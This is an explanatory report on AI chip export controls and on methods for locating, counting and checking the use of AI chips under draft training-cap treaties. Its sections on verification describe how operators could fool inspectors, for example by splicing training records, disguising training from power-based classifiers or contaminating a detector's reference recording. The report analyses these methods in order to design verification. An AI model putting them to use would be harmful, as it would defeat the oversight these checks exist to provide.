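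Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, because the rules covered sales but not remote use. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, and that it can cover chips already installed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

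The rule gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission. It also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop resale to China. It exempts computing for content recommendation systems. Chinese companies can also keep renting from data centres inside the United States.

The limit is high compared with those in the draft treaties. Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or 47 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep undeclared. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which both drafts ban training. The American rule would slow a Chinese developer that needs tens of thousands of chips for a leading model, but a developer could still train a model that the drafts would ban as too dangerous.

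### Smuggling

The first steps in a smuggling route are often legal. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to distributors and cloud companies. A buyer along the chain then gives a false destination or resells to a customer it should have refused. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

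In a larger case, US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, diverted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him later that month with Trump's backing. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China, although he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. The day before, Nvidia had announced that foreign firms that rent out its chips must use a tool to verify the chips' location.

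Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that smuggling would supply 7% of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and overseas rental nearly a third, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that is roughly right, Chinese companies were on course to get far more computing by renting it abroad, which the rules then allowed, than by smuggling chips. The proportions could change now that renting is harder.

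### China's controls on minerals

China also has power as a supplier. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. The ban was widely seen as retaliation for the new chip rules. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium.

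In April 2025, during the tariff war, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements. Many robots and drones have motors that use strong rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk said that month that the controls had affected Tesla's humanoid robot. In October, China announced rules for foreign-made products containing small amounts of its rare earths, similar to US rules for foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

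A trade truce suspended many of these measures in November 2025. China has extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing and a ban on sales to the US military remain, so Beijing can restore pressure quickly. Its controls have already affected American policy. According to The Business Times, Washington tacitly held off on new technology restrictions for a year in return for minerals.

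### What the controls have achieved

The November rule appears to be slowing some Chinese developers, although most of the evidence so far consists of forecasts. Moonshot, which prefers to rent chips abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said that computing available in China could not make up for that loss. Zhipu's next large model is also late, but its delay began before the rule. One source partly blamed American companies' efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

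ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that overseas rental supplied a fifth of China's computing in November 2026, and a third of its computing suitable for training the most advanced models. The six months in the title depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group thinks the United States will probably settle between strict enforcement and trading the controls away.

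Four years of controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best models by three to six months, and suggests that the gap could reach nine. This suggests that denying chips delays a capable rival by months rather than many years. It doesn't prove that the controls failed, since without them there might be no gap at all.

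The effect on Chinese chip production is harder to judge because the controls have opposing effects. Bans on Nvidia's best chips give Huawei and other Chinese firms customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, while bans on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many chips those firms can make. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German stock market site. Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that China still struggles to supply enough computing for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

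China's chip output has also depended on outside suppliers. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component that TSMC had made, and BIS tightened its checks on chip manufacturers in January 2025. China wanted to make its own chips well before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of its progress. They have probably made Chinese companies more willing to use domestic chips, while the limits on chipmaking tools have kept those chips scarce.

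### Denial and agreement

Export controls let the supplier decide what the target may have, whereas an agreement would hold both sides to the same limit and let others check. The target of export controls has every reason to evade them and hide its stock of chips. The controls also do nothing about a dangerous model from an American company. A supplier could use the lead it gains to be more careful, but it could just as easily move faster.

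Supporters can argue that the controls nonetheless create tools that a later agreement could use. TPP gives governments a common measure of chip performance. The November rule makes data centres identify their customers and counts the computing power of linked sites together, much as Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster does. The United States could also offer to ease the controls in return for limits on training. Neil Shah, a Counterpoint analyst quoted in *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, says the US has moved to "global compute governance".

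Critics reply that China will not trust safety proposals from a government that is trying to hold it back. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from an understanding between the two leaders, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. But days later Trump and Xi met and pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The following week, China also extended its pause on the minerals ban. These gestures are modest, but they are evidence against the claim that chip controls make talks impossible.

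China's drive for self-sufficiency is a more serious problem for a future agreement. Inspectors could compare what China declares with Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records, but those records don't cover chips that China designs and makes itself. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years. If it succeeds, Washington will lose most of its bargaining power over chips, and inspectors will need China's cooperation to find out how many chips it has.

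## Locating and counting AI chips

Inspectors cannot check what a chip is computing until they know where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten split verification into three problems: tracking newly made chips into supervised facilities, finding the chips that people already own, and making sure that supervised chips do nothing forbidden. They think tracking new chips is feasible today. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail, as better software reduces the computing needed for a violation.

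### From the factory to the scrapyard

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on a processor. Inspectors could use its delivery records to identify the factories that can make the most advanced chips, although Chinese manufacturers have produced AI processors with older equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think that most AI chips come from only two or three of its plants. Inspectors at those plants could count the processors that leave the production line and those that pass testing.

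SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished chip. Every chip of a given model contains the same amount of memory, so inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of finished chips. If more memory was delivered than the recorded chips contain, someone has either stockpiled it or made chips without recording them.

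Chips become harder to trace after packaging. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. Each sale leaves a contract, an invoice, a shipping document and a warehouse receipt, but these records may be spread across a dozen companies in several countries.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would add records for the rest of a chip's life. When a chip was installed, its serial number and location would go into a register. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not write off a chip and then quietly repair it.

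Koopmanschap and Barten think this system could work because there are so few chip factories. In the worst case, governments could stop production there. The argument depends on the cooperation of every country with a chip industry, including China, which makes some of its own chips.

### Registers, seals and shipping records

A register lists chips by owner and site, based on owners' declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could set one up in less than a year. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A register needs no new technology, but owners can hide chips by not declaring them.

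Serial numbers let an inspector match a chip to its entry in the register. A printed number is easy to copy, so Scher and Thiergart want each chip to prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Many AI chips already have such a key, but nobody has shown that it would withstand an attack by a determined government with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart think a secure version would take one to three years.

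Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened or moved equipment since the last inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that seals suited to chips would take one to five years to develop. Seals don't stop anyone from taking a chip, and someone has to check them in person.

Auditors can check an owner's account of its chips against customs and shipping records. They pick a random sample of chips and compare the licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipts for each. This method could start soon and is not very intrusive, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness on its own as low and expect it to catch only violators of low to moderate sophistication. Documents can be forged, and companies can conceal their real owners.

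### Location checks by signal delay

A chip with a secret key can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

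If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

Busy networks are the main source of error. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that the landmark must tolerate the slowest honest reply, and that each extra millisecond of tolerance lets a cheating chip be another 100 kilometres away. It proposes running the check over a low-latency 5G mobile service. In simulation, this reduced the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds and exposed every attempt to relay the signal over 300 kilometres of fibre. Ordinary internet connections are unlikely to do as well. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a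 test that used public measurement servers to check the location of a cloud machine. The test ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. That may be precise enough to identify the region a chip is in, but not the building.

Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the landmark and make the chip appear to be there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key. It also suggests letting the chip measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area, which would reveal less to a foreign inspector. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks highly effective and think exporters could introduce them in about a year. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the adversary is a powerful state, estimate two to four years. Delay checks miss chips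 that are in transit, in a warehouse, or kept disconnected by their owners.

### Finding data centres from outside

If an owner declares nothing, inspectors have to look for the data centre. A large one needs a heavy power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling equipment because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Both features are less distinctive at smaller sites.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment visible from above | When Scher and colleagues want it registered |
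|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | Industrial-scale plant | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

Governments already collect satellite images, and they do not need permission from the country being photographed. They can use the images to list suspicious buildings for on-site inspection. A building of about 2,000 square metres could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

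Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit on what satellites can detect on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state tries to hide one, they think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images but show the same roofs and chillers, and a government can close its airspace.

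Electricity records may reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster would be hard to pick out among millions of supermarkets, cold stores and similar customers. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own electricity won't appear in the utility's records. Scher and colleagues note that new transmission lines would be visible from space even if a state later buried them. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power a secret site without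 using the grid.

The limit will also rise as chips become more efficient. According to Scher and Thiergart, computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this continues, a 10-megawatt building filled with new chips in three years would hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies could start immediately, using methods they already have. Financial investigators would look for large unexplained purchases of chips or cooling equipment. Interviewers would talk to the electricians, cooling technicians and hardware dealers who work on data centres. Both methods would produce leads about sites and owners, which inspectors would then have to confirm.

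Intercepted communications are of limited use because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone must first place them near the right site. Governments are also reluctant to share what they learn if doing so would expose a source.

Whistleblowers can reveal sites that sensors would miss. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully divided secret project involves many people, and that an agreement this strict would exist only if fear of AI were widespread. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on other countries but only somewhat useful at home. The programmes are cheap, but a small site has few employees who could report it, and people in some countries would risk prison or worse by speaking. A lack of reports therefore doesn't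 show that a country has no hidden sites.

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can visit a declared building and check the serial numbers on the register against the chips in the racks. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the chips on the register are missing, checking 300 chosen at random from it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, however large the data centre is.

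Sampling works only if inspectors can tell real chips from fakes. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet and test that the equipment works. They also propose asking an owner to send back a specific chip at short notice, which is difficult if the chip is already in another country. They rate this method highly effective too, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

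Video inspections cost less, but AI-generated footage could deceive the viewer. For sites that need constant supervision, Scher and Thiergart suggest jointly monitored gates and inspectors' own cameras to stop anyone removing chips between visits. They think states could have the gates working in less than two years.

### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct (the declared material is where the state says it is) and complete (the state has left nothing out). They can test correctness by visiting sites and measuring the material. Completeness is harder to test because they have to show that there is no undeclared material anywhere in the country.

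Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material, and Iraq passed their inspections while running a secret uranium enrichment programme that the agency uncovered only after the Gulf War. In 1992, the agency's samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which since 1997 has required the states that accept it to declare more of their nuclear activities. It also gives inspectors wider access, including the right to take environmental samples outside declared sites.

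Advanced chips come from so few factories that production records could give inspectors a good estimate of the world total. Nuclear inspectors lack this advantage because many countries have uranium in the ground. But chips would be much harder to detect than uranium enrichment, which leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab years later. Chips leave no such trace, and from a distance they are hard to distinguish from other computers.

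The production total allows inspectors to do their accounts:

missing chips = chips produced − chips certified as destroyed − chips found at declared sites

Suppose factories have produced ten million H100-equivalents, nobody has destroyed any, and inspectors find 9.9 million. The missing 1% amounts to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These could be in one large secret data centre, in ten sites of 10,000 each, which is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably reveal, or in 6,250 clusters of 16, which the draft by Scher and colleagues allows people to keep undeclared. There may also be no secret project, because companies lose paperwork and throw broken equipment away. Inspectors can't distinguish cheating from bad bookkeeping using the accounts alone, even though a single cluster of 100,000 could exceed the draft's training cap within hours. To reduce the gap to 16 H100-equivalents,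 the records would have to be accurate to one part in 625,000.

Today's records are much worse than those in this example. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

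### Challenge inspections

An agreement needs a way to inspect places that a state has not declared. Scher and colleagues borrow one from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Under the convention, any party may demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host can protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter.

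No government has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly thirty years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and a first request would itself be a diplomatic crisis. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify it. If the other side has already cleared the site, inspectors will find nothing and the accuser will have helped a violator look innocent. The target may also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser. Governments have had less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification in private. When reports emerged of chemical attacks in Syria, the convention's secretariat sent fact-finding missions without any state having to request a challenge inspection.

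The power to demand a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, since a violator can't be sure that nobody will use it. But relying on it to find hidden chips under an AI agreement would be a considerable risk. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, made inspections routine, with hundreds in its first few years, so that a visit did not imply an accusation. AI negotiators could similarly give each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits, including some to undeclared buildings. The draft by Scher and colleagues is weaker than the chemical convention in one respect. Challenge inspections need approval by consensus from the draft's Executive Council, whose initial members are just the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection on its own soil.

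### Gathering chips in declared sites

Scher and colleagues propose concentrating chips in fewer places to make them easier to find. Their draft would give each state 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters would generally have to move their chips to a shared facility, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

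Concentrating chips at fewer sites would let a limited number of inspectors cover most of the world's chips and make any unexplained cluster more suspicious. It would also make the chips easier to disable if a state broke the agreement, which is one reason a government might resist. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be especially unwilling to put their computers on a list that rivals can read.

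The timetable is ambitious and somewhat inconsistent. The treaty text requires all covered clusters to be in declared facilities within 120 days, while the implementation plan allows two years to find those between 16 and 100. The longer period seems more realistic. Starting with the largest sites would bring most chips under supervision quickly, because a few facilities hold most of them. Scher and colleagues admit that announcing such a schedule would also give a state more time to hide chips.

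### Old chips, small sites and gaming cards

Even perfect control of new production would not cover chips sold before the regime began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and few of the buyers would register them voluntarily. The draft offers owners money or subsidised electricity to bring their chips in. The problem should shrink over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a secret project could not buy replacements. But if software keeps improving, the chips that still work would become more useful each year.

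Small sites matter because a state could link several of them for one training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to find reliably. They would therefore concentrate on tracking chips from the factory and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. This approach makes sense for chips made in future, but it does little about those already in private hands, to which Koopmanschap and Barten's warning about hidden capacity applies.

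Consumer hardware is even harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it out of their analysis, but the draft by Scher and colleagues counts it towards the cluster limit. An Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card is a third as fast as an H100 by the US government's measure of chip performance, so 48 reach that limit. Read literally, the draft would require an internet café with 49 high-end gaming computers to declare itself to an international authority. Gaming cards are much less practical than data-centre chips for training large models, and Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice anyone who pooled them on a large scale. They warn that if such pooling became efficient, a regime would have to either leave those cards unmonitored or intrude on the privacy of ordinary computer owners.

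## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors in a declared data centre can count the chips, but they can't see what the chips are computing. The same chips could answer customers' questions by day and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors could find out if they had free access to the computers, but that would also expose the owner's model weights, training data and customers' questions, some of which might come from the host country's armed forces. Inspectors therefore have to establish that no forbidden training took place, and learn almost nothing else in the process.

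According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, inspectors have to check that the jobs an operator declares happened as described and obeyed the rules, and that the chips did no other large jobs. The paper covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaties also ban smaller runs, so methods that work at that scale could miss a run that only just breaks the rules.

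### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it.

| Layer | What inspectors examine | Who has to trust what | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip ran | Inspectors have to trust the operator's chips | Partial versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
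| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Both sides have to trust the tap | Designs only, with the analysis unsolved |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature and similar readings | Both sides have to trust the sensors and the computers that analyse the readings | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff have to trust inspectors to protect them | Could start at short notice |
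| Staff interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Inspectors have to judge who is lying | Could start at short notice |
| National intelligence | Spies' reports, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Other members have to trust the state that supplies it | Already operating |

Security features in the chip would give the fullest view of how it is used. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which could log every job and sign the log with a secret key. But inspectors would be relying on hardware that belongs to the party they are inspecting, and perhaps on a designer and a factory in the same country. Such features also have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's equivalents. Manufacturers usually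 can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

A network tap is a separate device that copies a random sample of the data on a cable. Operators can add one to existing equipment, and its designers can put security ahead of speed. The inspectors' country could hide a spying or sabotage function in it, and the operator could tamper with it, so Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that both sides vet, with each free to take a few devices apart. Taps right next to the chips would capture the most data, but the connections there are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes per second, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody yet knows how to use such samples to identify reliably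 which program a cluster ran.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the tap at the edge of the data centre instead. A gateway there would calculate a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and can't be used to rebuild it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of the signal to confirm that nothing else was leaking out. The gateway would also overwrite the parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message. The gateway wouldn't stop secret training inside the building, but it would make it hard to send the finished model out through the cables. Someone would still have to search people leaving the building for storage devices. The gateway is so far only a design, though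 Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Analogue sensors measure the chips' physical behaviour, mainly how much power they draw. They are simpler than taps and fit existing hardware, but they give less precise evidence. The most precise measurements could require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

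The other three layers, whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering, depend on the many people a large project needs. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Meta's on Llama 3 names 529. Baker and colleagues propose that operators send relevant staff on regular visits to an office guarded by inspectors. All visits would last the same time, so that a whistleblower's visit would look like anyone else's. Interviews can also expose what staff are trying to hide, because colleagues' false stories may not match. A list of permitted questions would limit leaks of trade secrets. Intelligence agencies don't need the operator's permission, but other governments may find the agencies' claims hard to check. All three layers will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a project is doing.

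To defeat the chips' security, a government would need hardware specialists and probably people inside a factory, any of whom might reveal the scheme. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A small, loyal team could keep the secret in interviews, but power meters might still show more activity than the forged logs explained. However, taps and sensors may both send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, so a government that compromised those computers could defeat both layers at once.

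### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declaration is to repeat part of the declared work. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this, while seven include on-site inspections.

During a training run, the operator saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It keeps them with the code and training data and gives the inspectors a hash of each item, so it can't alter the record later without detection. The inspectors pick some segments of the run at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The operator delivers the files for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the room.

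The cluster confirms that the files match their hashes, loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the same data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. It might report only "pass" or "fail". *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version in which a customer repeats blocks of a provider's work inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. The blocks are independent, so several enclaves can check different blocks at the same time.

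If a share *q* of the entries in the record is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, then:

probability of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one, the same as for missing chips on a register. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors would need 3,200 checks to raise it to 96%.

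The formula assumes a complete record, a random choice and a reliable comparison. Inspectors can't select an undeclared job, because it has no entry. If the operator can predict or influence the choice, it can put its false entries where inspectors won't look, so inspectors should choose only after they have the hashes. If the comparison catches only half of the false entries it examines, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

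Reliable comparison is hard because honest reruns don't always give identical results. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and thousands of chips working together don't always add them in the same order. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is difficult in training systems built for speed, so it accepts small differences, up to a limit based on measurements. A looser limit means fewer false accusations but makes cheating easier to hide. Inference is easier to compare, and Baker and colleagues think operators could make it exactly repeatable by using whole-number arithmetic, recording the random numbers and repeating entire batches of questions.

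A dishonest operator could also produce a false record that passes the rerun. It could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. A 30-day run with a checkpoint every ten minutes has 4,320 segments, and only the one at the join would be false, so 300 random checks would have about a 7% chance of picking it. Tests that need little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights, work better because they can be run on every segment. An operator might instead write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the training data, and a rerun on the trusted cluster would produce the same weights. Baker and colleagues would require random starting weights and a random order of data, and would check that each checkpoint has memorised the data supposedly used just before it. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a fixed random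 order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

The trusted cluster also has to be fairly large. If the 30-day run used 10,000 chips, repeating 300 segments would take 500,000 chip-hours, or three weeks on 1,000 chips. With a checkpoint every minute, the same number of checks would take about two days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many copies of the model.

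### Hours missing from the record

To find undeclared jobs, inspectors can compare the time the chips were running with the time the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares 10²⁵ operations and says its chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. At that speed, the work would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the declaration seems to account for nearly all of them. But if the chips achieved 50%, the work took only 5.6 million chip-hours. In the other 1.6 million, the operator could have done almost 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times the treaty cap.

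Inspectors could guard against deception by assuming that every operator is highly efficient, but honest operators that are less efficient would then have hours they couldn't explain. Utilisation is hard to judge from outside because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Better computer models of each workload would narrow the range, and inspectors could help operators reach the assumed efficiency. Operators could also pad their records, for instance by declaring the same job twice, so inspectors would need to search for duplicates and wasted calculations.

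Power readings give another estimate of the total, but a chip's energy use per operation varies too. In a large data centre, even a small percentage error could hide a run above the cap. Chip-hour accounting is therefore better for catching a big secret project than for enforcing the drafts' numbers exactly.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference often look different from outside, which would make it easier to check a rule that bans large training runs but allows inference. At each step of training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights, which they don't do during inference. This exchange produces heavy traffic between chips and a regular rhythm in their power use.

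Software can learn to recognise AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only when nobody was trying to deceive them. The paper also notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate simulations.

Later tests included attempts to disguise workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two of them. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current that a chip drew, and their classifier was 97% accurate on model families it had not been trained on. When they diluted a light form of fine-tuning to disguise it, detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a test that looked for each weight update raised detection to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98%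 across nine types, but detected only 43% of one disguised form of training.

Kimpson recorded permitted work and had a program flag anything that differed from it, rather than teaching the program to recognize cheating. He attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 23.4 hours of recordings, including training disguised in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of forbidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

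These are good results for a single chip running a small model with 168 million parameters. Monitoring a data centre would be much harder. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or demand stronger evidence before acting. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

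His most useful finding concerns the reference recording. When he left out periods in which the chip was idle, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Contaminating the recording was more dangerous. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs, and permitted work caused no extra alarms. The program still caught undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a routine test. Inspectors would need full control of the chip while making the recording, which makes monitoring from outside somewhat less attractive.

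Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that depends less on interpreting signals. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Exchanging corrections to a model's weights during training takes far more capacity than sending text answers. For a model with 100 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second. The same link could carry answers to thousands of users. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without showing anyone their code.

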